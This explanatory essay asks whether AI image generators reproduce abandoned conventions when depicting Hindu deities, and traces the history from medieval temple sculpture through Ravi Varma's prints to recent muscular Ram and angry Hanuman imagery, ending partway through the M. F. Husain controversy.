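# When AI Image Models Reproduce Norms a Community Has Abandoned: Hindu Deities from Temple Sculpture to Print

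## What it means for a model to follow an abandoned norm

Saraswati is the Hindu goddess of learning, speech, music and the arts. A user can type "a picture of the goddess Saraswati" into a text-to-image model, a program that produces a picture from a written request, or prompt. This prompt doesn't specify a century, medium or purpose, but artists have depicted Saraswati in different ways over at least a thousand years.

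Some of the features that identify Saraswati have hardly changed. The Walters Art Museum's *Sarasvati*, a sandstone figure from northern India of the tenth or eleventh century, has four arms and holds a palm-leaf manuscript and a vina, a lute-like instrument. Both objects appear again in The Met's *Saraswati, goddess of learning*, a chromolithograph (a colour print from several stones or plates) of 1894–1900 after the Indian painter Raja Ravi Varma.

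Her dress and surroundings differ between the sculpture and the print. The *Sarasvati* at CSMVS, a museum in Mumbai, is a twelfth-century stone figure from Karnataka in southern India. The curators list a heavy necklet, a long beaded necklace, thick bangles and anklets, big earrings, a three-tiered tiara, a belt, and a sacred thread across the upper abdomen. They mention no upper garment, but they don't call her bare-bodied. She holds a noose in one hand. Ravi Varma's goddess wears a Maharashtrian-style sari and sits on a rock at the water's edge, and The Met notes that she has a peacock beside her instead of the conventional swan. Dehejia (2022), in *Imagery by Raja Ravi Varma*, attributes the difference between such prints and ancient sculpture to the painter's perspective and naturalistic landscapes.

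A model given the bare prompt must draw some garment or none, and a landscape or a carved stone surround. Mixing the two styles, for example by drawing a sari with a noose, is also a choice. A convention is a regular way of showing something, and it is also a norm when people feel that departing from it is wrong. Dress has become a norm for at least some viewers. Impart's *The Nude Body in Indian Art Past and Present*, an art-history course, describes the female nude as ubiquitous in ancient Indian art and records that some twentieth-century painters were heavily criticized for painting it.

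### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model learns from a training corpus of images, captions and other texts. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can produce pictures that fit their captions. The model acquires statistical associations between Saraswati's name and the shapes, colours and objects that tended to accompany it, and uses them to generate new pictures, so nobody has to write a rule about what she wears. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input and answers in text, so researchers can use one to label thousands of generated pictures that would take people weeks to sort.

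A text-to-image model's default output is what it produces when the prompt names the subject but no period, style or purpose. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a request for "a wedding cake", which may always yield a tall, tiered, white one. The paper calls this "attribute hallucination", meaning that the image has an attribute the prompt did not imply. The term is a little harsh, because a cake has to have some colour and a picture of a goddess has to show her with or without a sari. The important questions are which attribute the model supplies and how regularly.

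One picture cannot show whether a model does something regularly. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, therefore generated three images for every prompt when they studied social stereotypes in Qwen-Image, an image generator from Alibaba. They wrote each scene in three versions. One left the attribute open ("a person sprinting on a track field"), one added the stereotyped attribute and one added its opposite. A vision-language model then labelled each picture with one of the two attributes or "neither". When the prompt left the attribute open, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% the opposite. The study kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward the stereotype, so these figures do not estimate how often image models stereotype in general. They also depend on which model labels the pictures. GPT-5.4 labelled 60% of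 the same pictures "neither", 37% as the stereotype and 3.5% as the opposite. Both models found the stereotype far more often than its opposite, but their percentages differed, which is a reason for caution whenever one model grades another.

The same experiment distinguishes what a model draws by default from what it can draw on request. In the scenes where all three open-ended images showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, while explicit requests for its opposite succeeded only 54% of the time and still produced the stereotype in 31% of images. A strong default can therefore sometimes override a clear instruction. Similarly, a model might draw an old convention unprompted but be able to draw the current one well when asked, which would help only users who know to ask for it.

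(Researchers also use "default images" in a narrower sense. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) the phrase means the familiar pictures that the generator Midjourney falls back on when a prompt contains words it has not learned.)

### Three conditions for lag

Lag is the gap between the convention a model follows by default and the one a community follows now, where the model's is the older. It requires three things to be true:

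1. The community once followed convention A.
2. The community now follows a different convention, B.
3. The model produces A when the prompt names no period.

Art historians can establish that a convention changed, but finding out whether a model produces the old convention requires experiments on that model. A well-documented change makes a lag seem likely, but it doesn't prove that one exists in the model's output. The more general claim that models trail behind social change has good support for language models. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that four of them, asked about countries with no year given, gave answers that best matched values surveys between 4.5 and 7 years older, on average, than the latest. But values on a questionnaire are very different from the dress of a goddess, and the direct evidence for image models and Hindu deities is much thinner.

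To follow an abandoned norm, a model must also produce images that match that norm, not just images that fail to match the current one. *Going PLACES* (2026) includes reports from testers in India who asked for Boyakonda Gangamma, a local goddess, and got generic pictures of unrelated people. These pictures reflect a gap in what the model learned, not an older convention, because no earlier generation of worshippers pictured her that way.

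All of this assumes that we can identify the community, which is hard with Saraswati. The Walters Art Museum notes that Hindus, Jains and Buddhists all worship her. The Los Angeles County Museum of Art (LACMA) has a Sarasvati from 1153 that a Jain pontiff consecrated, so the older sculptures do not record Hindu practice alone. Even among Hindus, the community is hard to define. In *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) treat Hinduism as a plural set of traditions that colonial scholarship, print and present-day politics have all reshaped. They interviewed members of Bangladesh's Hindu population of about 13 million, partly because accounts of the religion often rely on templates centred on India. In their view, any depiction of a deity draws on a particular regional, devotional or theological frame.

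This matters for the definition because two groups can follow A and B at the same time. Suppose that families in one region keep prints of Ravi Varma's goddess on the wall while sculptors elsewhere still carve her in the medieval manner for temples. Then nobody has abandoned the medieval manner, and a model that follows it favours one living group over another. That may be a fault, but the fault is partiality, and newer data would not obviously correct it. A single worshipper might even expect the print at home and the carved figure in the temple. Anyone who claims that a model lags therefore has to name the people whose convention changed and say what they use the picture for. They should also say who speaks for those people, because political movements have an interest in which images stand for Hinduism, as Das and colleagues observe.

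### Stereotypes, anachronisms and missing facts

A stereotype can look old-fashioned without ever having been true of most of the people it depicts. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), South Asian focus groups discussed a Stable Diffusion model that, given the prompt "A Family Celebrating Eid", put even children in headscarves and religiously traditional clothes. Image generators have changed a great deal since then, so this example is weak evidence about current systems. The paper treats the picture as a media trope that makes Muslim lives one-dimensional. Calling it lag would require evidence that Muslim families once generally dressed their small children that way for Eid. A picture can be both a lag and a stereotype if it shows a custom that the community once followed and has since dropped, but that survives as an outsider's cliché.

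An anachronism is something that doesn't belong to the period the user asked for, usually because it is too modern. If the prompt were "a twelfth-century stone Saraswati from Karnataka" and the model drew the goddess in a Maharashtrian sari on a rock by a lotus pond, it would have used a nineteenth-century composition for a medieval subject. In a case of lag, the prompt gives no period. The same picture can therefore be right or wrong depending on the prompt. A heavily jewelled figure with a noose and a sacred thread is a good answer to the twelfth-century prompt, and is a candidate for lag only if the prompt mentions no period.

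A model may also lack a recent fact or not look it up. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked AI agents with web search to suggest leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Anne Hidalgo was an obvious suggestion until she left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. For changes of office like this one, the agents' accuracy was typically 15 points lower than when the researchers asked directly whether the person still held the post, even with the agents set to high reasoning effort. The agents could find the fact, but in about half of the failures, at the median, they never searched for it.

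A model can name a former mayor or depict a goddess in an outdated way when nothing in the request hints that things may have changed. A single search can correct the error about the mayor, because Hidalgo left office on a known date and the question has one correct answer. The change to showing Saraswati in a sari has no official date. An agent that searched for pictures of her would find many, most of them authentic, and would still have to decide which represent present practice.

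### "Temporal bias" and the many dates in a corpus

The nearest thing to lag in the literature on AI errors is "temporal bias". Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, include it in a catalogue of thirty kinds of bias meant to help developers verify their systems. On their definition it arises when developers train a model on a static snapshot of data that does not account for changing trends, knowledge or social norms. Among its effects they list old political office-holders, out-of-date prices, and "obsolete social attitudes", such as gender roles that were prevalent when someone collected the data and are inappropriate now. Their worked example is a financial chatbot trained in 2020 that still recommends Zoom and Peloton shares in 2025. (In language research the phrase can mean something else again. *Hatevolution* (2025) uses it for performance that declines over time.)

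The definition mentions social attitudes, which brings it close to the case of Saraswati, but the mechanism behind it does not fit. Maghool and Ceravolo describe each bias with three sets: *S*, what the real situation requires; *D*, what the data contain; and *M*, what the model has learned. In temporal bias, a growing region of *S* lies outside both *D* and *M* because the world has changed and the model cannot learn the change from data that lack it. The apparent remedy is newer data.

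Ravi Varma's Saraswati was in print before 1900, so any corpus that developers assembled from the web in the past few years could contain many copies of it, along with modern imitations. If a model still draws the medieval goddess by default, *D* contains both the current convention and the older one, and the model has reproduced the one that is no longer present practice. In the same notation, this is a region where *M* and *D* overlap outside *S*. The two authors use that region for several other biases, but not for the temporal one, because their definition assumes data fixed at one date, whereas a corpus contains material from many dates.

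*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text, using OLMo 2, a language model whose training data are public and run to December 2023. In phrases of the form "In 2008", the most frequent year was 2008 in the data for the first stage of the main training and 2010 in the data for the second. When the resulting models were prompted to state the current year, the smaller one gave 2011 on average and the larger 2016, with a good deal of scatter. Their grammar implied a later present, since the two models switched from "was" to "is" or "will" after "In [year] there" at 2023 and 2024. Further training on instructions then raised the stated year to 2023. These results concern calendar years in text, so they can't be applied directly to pictures, but they do show that the date a model falls back on can be more than a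 decade earlier than the latest date in its training data.

A picture can have several dates, which complicates the matter further. A photograph that a museum uploads this year may show a twelfth-century carving, so a corpus of only this year's files would still be full of medieval conventions. The carving may also follow an older style. An inscription on LACMA's Sarasvati records that the sculptor Jagadeva made it in 1153 as a copy of an image damaged the year before, and the curators see its restrained ornament as eleventh-century in style. A caption reading "1153" would be correct but would still mislead a model about what was usual then.

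The available image files also don't represent what artists made or what worshippers used. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes museum and archive datasets as selective records of what institutions collected and made visible. A model that seems to have learned what a period's art looked like may instead have learned what institutions chose to collect. For Saraswati, this could favour stone over paper, since curators carefully photograph and caption temple carvings, while nobody catalogues the print on a dashboard. The opposite bias is just as possible. According to Dehejia, copies of Ravi Varma's goddesses hang in homes, shops, taxis and auto rickshaws all over India, and people can post any number of snapshots of them online. If those snapshots outnumber the museum photographs in a corpus, a model may well draw Saraswati in a sari by default,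 and its output would not lag behind current practice.

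## The historical record: Hindu deities from temple sculpture to printed pictures

The balance between sculptures and prints in a training corpus matters only if the two depict Hindu deities differently enough for viewers to care. They differ in dress, anatomy, setting, the placement of extra arms and the animals shown beside the deities. Several of these differences arose within a few decades in the nineteenth century.

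### The carved body

*Recognizing the Gods*, an essay the art historian Vidya Dehejia wrote for the Met in 2007, describes the aim of Indian sculptors as a stylized ideal. They did not work from live models. For women, the ideal was a narrow waist, broad hips and high, rounded breasts. Sculptors gave the same body to goddesses and ordinary women, and made gods and mortals equally sensuous. To tell whether a woman on a temple wall is divine, a viewer has to look for other signs, such as an animal mount (Parvati, the wife of the god Shiva, has a lion). Hand gestures convey a deity's mood and meaning. A raised palm facing the worshipper offers protection, and a lowered hand with the fingers pointing down grants a favour.

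The museum's *Standing Parvati*, a copper-alloy figure from Tamil Nadu in southern India, dates from about the first quarter of the tenth century. Parvati wears a crown and jewellery above the waist and a thin, clinging cloth below it. *The Body Adorned* (Dehejia, 2009), a study of the human figure in Indian art, includes another Tamil bronze of the same goddess, here called Uma, from about 1012. It also includes northern sandstone sculptures of Lakshmi, the goddess of prosperity, with her husband Vishnu at Khajuraho (about 955), and of Durga defeating the buffalo demon at Jagat in Rajasthan (about 960).

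Male gods are as richly adorned. A bronze Shiva from Tiruvenkadu, made around 1011, wears a short waist-cloth, a jewelled hip-belt, a forehead band, earrings, necklaces, a sacred thread, armlets, bracelets, anklets, and rings on his fingers and toes. Dehejia pairs this bronze with a twelfth-century stone dancer from northern India, who has full breasts, a long swinging necklace and a translucent scarf that blows away from her body. Scholars cannot tell whether she is a celestial being or a human entertainer.

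"Bare" is a slightly misleading word for these figures. According to Garage's summary of *The Body Adorned*, ornament protects the body and makes it complete, and going without it invites misfortune. A goddess in necklaces and a hip-belt was therefore properly dressed. Cloth could matter too, at least to the guild of silk weavers that built a temple at Mandasore in central India. Dehejia quotes an inscription of 529 from the temple, which compares the region to a beautiful young woman who will not go to meet her lover, even in gold necklaces and flowers, until she has put on coloured silk.

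Some female figures in temples are more fully exposed. Pravada's *Issues at Stake*, a statement defending the painter M. F. Husain when he faced a criminal case for depicting Saraswati unclothed, cites the yakshis (female nature spirits) and, as a starker example, the fertility goddess Lajja Gauri. These examples establish that nudity was accepted in temples, but not that it was usual for Saraswati herself.

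### What the texts prescribed

Treatises on art, called *shilpa shastras*, prescribed what each part of a sculpted body should resemble. A woman's torso should look like a double-headed thunderbolt or Shiva's waisted drum, and a man's like the front view of a bull's head. Arms should look like green bamboo, especially in the south, and eyes like a carp or a lotus petal. Dehejia writes that eyes resembling anything else found little favour, so these comparisons were norms as well as conventions.

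The rules left little room for personal style. Sculptors who worked on the Hoysala temples of Karnataka often carved their names under their figures, so historians can follow one man through his career. Dehejia compared what the sculptor Malitamma carved at Amritapura in his youth, at Harnahalli in his maturity and at Somnathpur in old age, and saw no noticeable difference. She also saw no meaningful difference between his figures at Somnathpur and those of his colleague Chaudaya. Following the rules didn't make a sculptor good, however, since poor sculptors also carved eyes shaped like carp.

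The rules above concern the shape of the body, and none of them requires a sculptor to leave a goddess's breasts uncovered. Dehejia also draws on court poetry and royal inscriptions, which praise the same kind of body, but Owen points out in a review of *The Body Adorned* that Dehejia does not argue that the texts caused the images. Dehejia thinks that sculptors and poets borrowed from each other.

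She also argues that the finest sculpture had a narrow audience. Kings built many of the great temples to affirm their conquest of a region, and mainly princes, officials and Brahmin priests could appreciate the carving. Most villagers worshipped, and still worship, at small shrines where a rounded stone represents Shiva or a stone daubed with vermilion represents the goddess. So even in the tenth century, temple sculpture was only the best-documented of several ways to represent the deities.

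### From Calcutta woodcuts to the Ravi Varma Press

Families kept images of gods at home long before printing. These were usually small icons of clay or metal, according to The Met's *Household Gods*, an exhibition of devotional prints that runs until June 2027. Wealthier Indians also had painted images. By the first half of the nineteenth century, printers in the Battala district of Calcutta were selling woodcuts coloured by hand. According to the museum, photography fatally disrupted traditional painting from the middle of the century, shortly before lithographic presses created a new market for pictures of gods.

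The Calcutta Art Studio was the most important of the early publishers. Former students of the Calcutta School of Art founded it in 1878 and applied the Western academic methods they had learned there to Indian gods, according to a caa.reviews review of *Photos of the Gods* by the anthropologist Christopher Pinney. The studio's *Goddess Kali* of 1883, included in Google Arts & Culture's *A Century Of Sacred Art*, shows the goddess with dark blue or black skin. Between about 1885 and 1895 the studio also issued the ten Mahavidyas, tantric forms of the goddess, two to a sheet with captions in Bengali and English. A rival firm, the Chore Bagan Art Studio, added two winged angels with garlands to an 1890 print of the gods Vishnu and Shiva together.

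Presses in western India developed their own style. The Chitrashala Press opened in Poona in 1878, and by 1886 the Chitrapriyaprakash Press in Bombay was selling a print of Vishnu on his serpent couch. Google Arts & Culture calls the western Indian style more robust than the Bengali one. The Calcutta prints reflected Bengali religion in their choice of gods and sometimes in their iconography.

Ravi Varma thus came to printing late. He was a largely self-taught painter from Kerala who sold large oil paintings to Indian princes, and an official named Madhava Rao suggested that he have them reproduced. In 1894 he and his brother opened the Ravi Varma Fine Arts Lithographic Press in Bombay with German machinery and a German technician, Fritz Schleicher. Workers prepared a separate stone for each colour and ran the paper through the press once per stone, so a large print in thirteen colours needed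 thirteen passes. Preparing the stones was slow, but additional copies were cheap to print once they were ready.

Ravi Varma's press issued his *Lakshmi* and *Saraswati* in September 1894, and the Museum of Art & Photography in Bengaluru counts them among his most recognizable images. Other firms soon copied them. In the 1930s S. S. Brijbasi and Sons became the leading publisher of god prints and hired painters from the pilgrimage town of Nathdwara, but it also sold a postcard of Saraswati in Ravi Varma's style.

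Most of the prints that Ravi Varma's press issued up to the 1930s were by other, mostly anonymous artists, and Google Arts & Culture notes that people often credit them to him to raise their prestige and price. In *Photos of the Gods*, Pinney places him alongside his contemporaries to counter the legend around him. The year 1894 is therefore a convenient date for the spread of the new look across India, but not for its beginning.

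### What changed in the picture

#### Dress

Ravi Varma dressed Saraswati in a Maharashtrian sari, but he draped Lakshmi's pink sari in a way that matched no known regional style of the time. Women copied the drape from the print, and it is now the standard way to wear a sari.

The history of the blouse is less clear. *Religious imperialism at the heart of a plural society*, a column in DNA, says that many Hindus believe the goddess has always worn a blouse, but that the garment in its present form was virtually unknown in the subcontinent before Queen Victoria's reign. It dates Durga's blouse to the mid-nineteenth century, decades before Ravi Varma's press. The column is a polemic, so its dates need support from other sources. Ravi Varma himself did not always include a blouse. One of his popular prints shows Mohini, Vishnu's form as an enchantress, on a swing in a sari with no blouse.

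Artists could also cover a goddess without giving her clothes. According to the same column, the makers of some Kali images enlarged her garland of severed heads and brought her hair forward over her shoulders so that it hid her breasts. Both were already part of her iconography, so a list of Kali's attributes would be the same before and after this change, even though the picture would look quite different.

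#### Flesh and space

Medieval sculptors avoided imitating nature, whereas Ravi Varma used perspective, light and shade to place a solid-looking woman in a landscape. *Raja Ravi Varma* (Bernal, 2026) describes the 1894 prints as among the first to give Hindu goddesses naturalistic, human qualities. The Calcutta Art Studio had already been using academic methods for sixteen years by then.

Older signs survived in the new style. Lakshmi stands on a lotus in a woodland pool while an elephant swims toward her with a garland. Her two lower hands make the gestures of protection and blessing, which worshippers would have recognized on a medieval carving.

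#### Arms

Ravi Varma kept all four of Saraswati's arms. Earlier artists had generally placed a deity's additional hands behind the body, where they signified power and did not have to look anatomically plausible. Ravi Varma brought one forward, so that Saraswati seems to hold her book out to the viewer. The Brijbasi postcard repeats the gesture.

#### Saraswati's bird

In Ravi Varma's print of Saraswati, a peacock replaced the swan. The change matters because the mount helps viewers identify a deity, and the peacock already belonged to Skanda, the warlike son of Shiva and Parvati. The peacock did not displace the swan, which The Met's curators still call conventional. But in ThePrint's *Hindu gods like Rama & Shiva have six packs now*, the mythologist Devdutt Pattanaik writes that the bird in traditional Indian art was a goose, and that artists under colonial influence replaced it with the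 long-necked European swan. If he is right, the traditional-looking picture of Saraswati with a white swan is also partly modern.

Pattanaik also credits Ravi Varma with making the gods look like fair-skinned Brahmins and turning dark gods blue. The second claim can't be wholly right, because the Calcutta Art Studio's Kali was already blue or black in 1883.

### Who could own a god

The Met says that colour prints let "even the humblest home" put a picture of its chosen god in the household shrine. Prints lowered barriers of caste as well as price. Caste rules determined who could enter many temples and when, and both Bernal and the Museum of Art & Photography stress that prints brought the god to people whom priests kept out. These people still could not enter the temple, but they could now perform their own worship in front of an image much like the one in a richer neighbour's house.

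Buyers also framed and worshipped images that were not sold as sacred objects, such as advertising calendars and even cloth labels. Vinolia, an expensive soap brand, issued calendars with Ravi Varma's Lakshmi and Saraswati from the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s. An unknown artisan decorated one copy of the 1894 *Lakshmi* with real cloth over the goddess's printed sari.

This gave more people a stake in how the gods looked. A tenth-century sculptor had to satisfy a court, but a printer in 1910 had to satisfy anyone who could afford a picture for the wall. Outlook India's *The Invention of India* observes that calendars, posters and matchbox labels have made an originally Western way of picturing stories so familiar that it now counts as "the Indian look".

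### Why the goddess was covered

Historians and commentators have offered several compatible explanations for the sari and blouse, but these rest on very different kinds of evidence.

Colonial morality is the most familiar explanation. Dehejia cites Thomas Biggs, a nineteenth-century officer of the Bombay Artillery who was employed to photograph temple sculptures. He complained of "indecent sculptures" and took them as proof of India's moral decay, whereas Indian temple-goers felt awe and devotion. His complaint is good evidence of what a British officer thought, but not of whether a printer in Calcutta agreed. The Victorian date of the blouse fits this explanation, but it fits most of the others equally well. A rival chronology dates the disappearance of unclothed goddesses to the rise of the Mughal empire in the sixteenth century. If that is right, the British can only have strengthened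 an existing preference.

Obscenity law might have pushed printers in the same direction, but this is the weakest of the explanations. Direct evidence would be a case in which officials made a printer cover a goddess. The Museum of Art & Photography describes a case in which the government did interfere with a print of a goddess, but the authorities were worried about religious violence, not her clothing. In 1911 the Bombay government banned the Ravi Varma Press's *Ashtabhuja Devi*, a picture of an eight-armed goddess, because it thought the picture showed an attack on two butchers who had slaughtered a cow. Schleicher, who by then owned the press, agreed to darken the animal so that it looked more like a buffalo and to remove the blood from a sword.

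Another possibility is that Indians themselves wanted respectable goddesses. Ravi Varma's prints sold to a growing middle class, and the critic Geeta Kapur describes him as a nationalist who wanted a vision for the whole country. A sari that belonged to no particular region would have suited that purpose. People also judged his pictures by their decorum. Early in the twentieth century, the writer Sister Nivedita complained that every home had a copy of his painting of the heroine Shakuntala, which she described as a fat young woman lying on the floor to write a letter. Yet his print of Mohini on her swing also sold, and she wears no blouse in it. Perhaps buyers expected more clothing on a goddess they prayed to than on an enchantress they enjoyed looking at, but testing that guess would take a systematic count of the prints.

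European academic painting explains how these pictures render flesh and landscape much better than it explains why the goddesses wear saris. Ravi Varma learned by watching the Dutch-born portraitist Theodore Jensen and by studying British art magazines. But European academies taught students to draw from nudes. Ray (2015), in *The 'Effeminate' Buddha, the Yogic Male Body*, mentions that students at the Calcutta art school drew from plaster casts of Greek and Roman sculpture until its principal, E. B. Havell, threw the casts into a pond in 1904. The founders of the Calcutta Art Studio came from that school, and their training can't have taught them that an uncovered body was improper. Realism may have had an indirect effect, because a bare torso painted with soft skin and shadows looks like a particular woman's body in a way that a stylized bronze does not.

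The evidence for the theatre's influence is more specific. The Museum of Art & Photography matches Ravi Varma's print of Damayanti, the heroine of a Sanskrit epic, to a photograph of a stage show called *The Feast of Roses*. He kept the performer's pose and turned the folds of her costume into the pleats of a sari. He also drew on the Parsi and Marathi theatre of Bombay. For Calcutta, Pinney's *Photos of the Gods* (Reaktion Books) has a chapter on lithographs and popular theatre between 1870 and 1885. An artist who pictures a goddess as a performer playing her will naturally give her a costume. But Damayanti is a human princess, and one borrowed pose does not explain every goddess in print.

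The market explains how one version came to dominate. Kajri Jain, a historian of Indian calendar art, uses the term "bazaar economy" for the informal network of presses and traders that supplied these pictures, which ran alongside the corporate economy of the English-speaking elite. Printers in this network had good reason to copy what already sold. This explains why they kept printing Lakshmi in a pink sari, but not why she was first shown that way. Older Indian theory did not require pictures for the home to be modest. Dehejia cites the *Chitra-sutra*, a text on painting that may date from the sixth century, which permits only three moods in pictures for private houses, including the erotic.

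This evidence best supports the view that theatre and academic painting shaped particular pictures and the market spread them. Changing ideas of respectability, British or Indian, probably did much to make people see the covered goddess as the only proper one, but none of these accounts includes a printer's own explanation of why he covered her.

### Muscular and armed gods

Depictions of Hindu deities kept changing after the prints. Those of Ram, the hero of the *Ramayana* epic and an incarnation of Vishnu, and Hanuman, the monkey god who serves him, have changed much more recently than those of Saraswati.

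The theatre scholar Anuradha Kapur gave the best-known account of how Ram's image changed, which the Indian magazine *Open* summarizes. In the *Ramcharitmanas*, a devotional retelling of the epic, Ram is generous and tranquil and conspicuously lacks masculine assertiveness. Artists rarely showed him using his bow, because Hanuman supplied whatever force he needed. Kapur found that billboards in the 1989 election campaign showed Ram as angry and toned, carrying a trident, a sword and an axe as well as his customary bow. At the time, the Hindu nationalist Ram Janmabhoomi movement was campaigning to build a temple on the site of a sixteenth-century mosque in Ayodhya, the city its supporters regard as Ram's birthplace.

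The figures shown with Ram changed along with his body. Older pictures show him with his wife Sita, his brother Lakshman and Hanuman, as the magazine Frontline noted in an interview with the historian Ranabir Chakravarti. The media scholar Arvind Rajagopal says that the movement's publicity always showed Ram alone because people can identify more easily with an individual than with a family. Blank argues in *Ram and Ram Rajya* that the militant Ram is a recent development rather than a continuation of an ancient tradition.

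Vamsee Juluri, another media scholar, disagrees in part. He remembers a brave warrior Ram from the children's magazine *Chandamama* and from comics and films of the 1970s. He thinks the movement's posters changed only Ram's posture, making him more energetic and sometimes putting an arrow in his hand. He is partly supported by one of Open's own examples, a 1971 comic-book cover that shows a muscled Ram taking aim well before the 1989 campaign. The movement later put muscular images of Ram on billboards.

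Their roots may go back further. Ray describes how British writers called Indian men effeminate and how Indians responded by taking up gymnastics, athletics and martial arts. Some nationalists took the opposite course. Havell praised the rounded limbs and smooth skin of Buddha statues as a spiritual ideal above mere strength. Ray is writing about Buddhist sculpture and the history of art, so the connection to posters of Ram is only suggestive. But Ray's account does show that the soft male body of temple sculpture had become a political subject by about 1910.

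Hanuman's change is easier to see. Hyperallergic's *How Hindu Iconography Became an Extension of Right-Wing Nationalism* describes him in Pahari paintings, made in the Himalayan foothills from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, as a complete monkey except for his crown and loincloth. He usually sat at the feet of Ram and Sita. A Bombay print made between 1900 and 1915 shows him with an athlete's legs and a colonial-era beard. In 2015 the graphic designer Karan Acharya reduced him to a frowning face in orange and black, an image that spread to car windows, flags, T-shirts and watches.

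In *Anger as affect*, Menon (2026) studied this "angry Hanuman" through two years of fieldwork in Delhi, Hyderabad, Ahmedabad and Chennai. He photographed stickers, flags and posters, compared them with older prints in British collections, and talked to rickshaw drivers who had the sticker on their vehicles. He argues that decades of muscular Hanumans had already tied the god to physical force, so his face alone could now convey it. The image omits nearly all of Hanuman's traditional markers, including his mace and the mountain he often carries, and only the cleft lip identifies him.

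Menon reads the image as part of the formation of a Hindu nationalist public. Most drivers gave simpler reasons, saying that Hanuman was their favourite god and that the stickers were catchy and cheap. In a news video that Menon also uses, one driver said he displayed the face out of loyalty to the Bajrang Dal, a militant Hindu youth organization. Acharya denies that his Hanuman is angry. The spread of the image is much better documented than any single meaning for it.

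Hindu art has long included fierce gods such as Kali, who carries a severed head. The Met explains that wrathful images in South Asia are meant to protect. But giving an angry face to gods whom artists used to show as calm is new.

### Were the old images abandoned?

The Museum of Art & Photography claims that Ravi Varma's pictures erased earlier representations of the gods from public memory. This is at least plausible for pictures in homes, but plainly too strong for temples. *The Body Adorned* includes photographs of bronzes from the Chola dynasty, which ruled Tamil Nadu from the tenth to the thirteenth century, kept in a temple hall between festivals. These statues are roughly as old as the ones in museums, and priests still carry similar ones in procession.

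In temples, however, priests commonly dress a bronze in silk, jewels and flowers, which may leave little more than the face visible. A devotee can therefore revere a statue with a bare torso without ever picturing the goddess that way. The sari in Ravi Varma's prints may have seemed less of a break to worshippers than it does to museum visitors who see a print beside an undressed bronze.

Some Hindus also reject the newer convention. The DNA columnist, who calls the goddess his mother, tells those who would cover her, "Don't come draping my goddess." Depictions also vary by region, as they did among the early presses. Posters campaigning for the temple at Ayodhya showed Ram as a warrior, but the temple houses a statue of him as a five-year-old child. When it opened in January 2024, flags all over the city showed him as an armed adult.

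Pinney has a more general objection to the idea of abandonment, which Menon takes up. Commercial artists kept large collections of old pictures and constantly reused them, so new styles did not simply replace old ones. Pinney even writes that "no images ever die". That may be true, but people can stop following a norm while the older images survive. A new household print of Lakshmi with only jewellery above her waist would depart from what most buyers expect today, even though nobody objects to the bronze in the temple. The older convention can therefore fairly be called "abandoned" in newly made popular pictures of certain goddesses, but not in worship in general.

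The table describes what was typical of newly made images in each period. Older images remained in use throughout.

| Trait | Before about 1850, mainly temple sculpture | Prints, about 1878–1930 | Popular images since the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess's dress | Jewellery above the waist, thin cloth below | Sari, often with a blouse | Sari, in continuing copies of the prints |
| Body | Stylized ideal, shared by gods and mortals | Naturalistic flesh with light and shade | Naturalistic goddesses; muscular Ram, Shiva and Hanuman |
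| Setting | Temple wall, or a free-standing bronze | Landscape or room in perspective | Landscapes continue; also single figures and faces on plain orange |
| Extra arms | Generally behind the body | One of Saraswati's brought forward to offer her book | Forward in copies of Ravi Varma's design |
| Saraswati's bird | Goose or swan | Peacock in Ravi Varma's design | Peacock in copies of his design; the swan also survives |
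| Ram | Graceful and serene | Slim, usually with Sita, Lakshman and Hanuman | Often alone, muscular and drawing his bow; a child in the Ayodhya temple |
| Hanuman | A monkey with crown and loincloth in Pahari painting | Ram's devotee, sometimes with an athlete's build | Bodybuilder, or a frowning face alone |
| Where people saw the image | Temples, village shrines, small household icons | Household shrines, framed calendars | Also vehicles, flags, clothing and phones |

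## Disputes over which images of the gods are acceptable now

Museum collections show what artists once made, but legal and public disputes are better evidence of what offends people today. When somebody goes to court over a picture of a goddess, or a politician apologises for one, at least some people feel that the picture broke a norm. A dispute can't show how many people share that feeling, because in India a single person can start a criminal case by complaining directly to a magistrate, and people who don't mind a picture have no reason to go to court.

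A few objectors can still change what artists do. Harper's Bazaar India's *Why the female form is revered in history but censored* describes how outsiders disrupted nude drawing classes at a university in Baroda. The university then dropped live nude drawing from the syllabus, partly for fear of offending people outside the course and partly because it struggled to find models. But three of the 14 painting students at a later master's show exhibited full or partial nudes, so artists there had given up the nude less than the syllabus change suggests.

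### The case of M. F. Husain

Maqbool Fida Husain, the most celebrated Indian painter of his time, was a Muslim who often took his subjects from Hindu mythology. He made stylised drawings of several goddesses nude, including Saraswati. The campaign against these pictures began in 1996, years after the Saraswati drawing. Complainants in several states later accused him of promoting enmity between communities, insulting religious sentiments and dealing in obscene objects, according to ThePrint's *How Delhi HC had shut down all criminal cases against MF Husain*.

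The delay makes the campaign harder to interpret. The drawings had not changed, so either few of the objectors had seen them before or something outside the pictures had made them objectionable. The Hindu's editorial *An end to Husain’s travails* (2008) blames an orchestrated campaign by right-wing groups. If that is right, the number of complaints reflects organisation as much as feeling, though an organiser still needs people ready to take offence.

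The best-known judgment in the affair concerned a different painting, of a nude woman whose body follows the map of India, with her hair forming the Himalayas and a tear falling from her eye. Husain sold it privately in 2004. Two years later a charity advertised it in an online auction for earthquake victims in Kashmir, under the title "Bharat Mata" (Mother India, the nation pictured as a woman). Husain said he had never titled it. After large protests he apologised and withdrew it from the auction, but people in Maharashtra, Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh filed criminal complaints. The Supreme Court moved the cases to Delhi, where a magistrate summoned him, and he asked the Delhi High Court to stop the proceedings.

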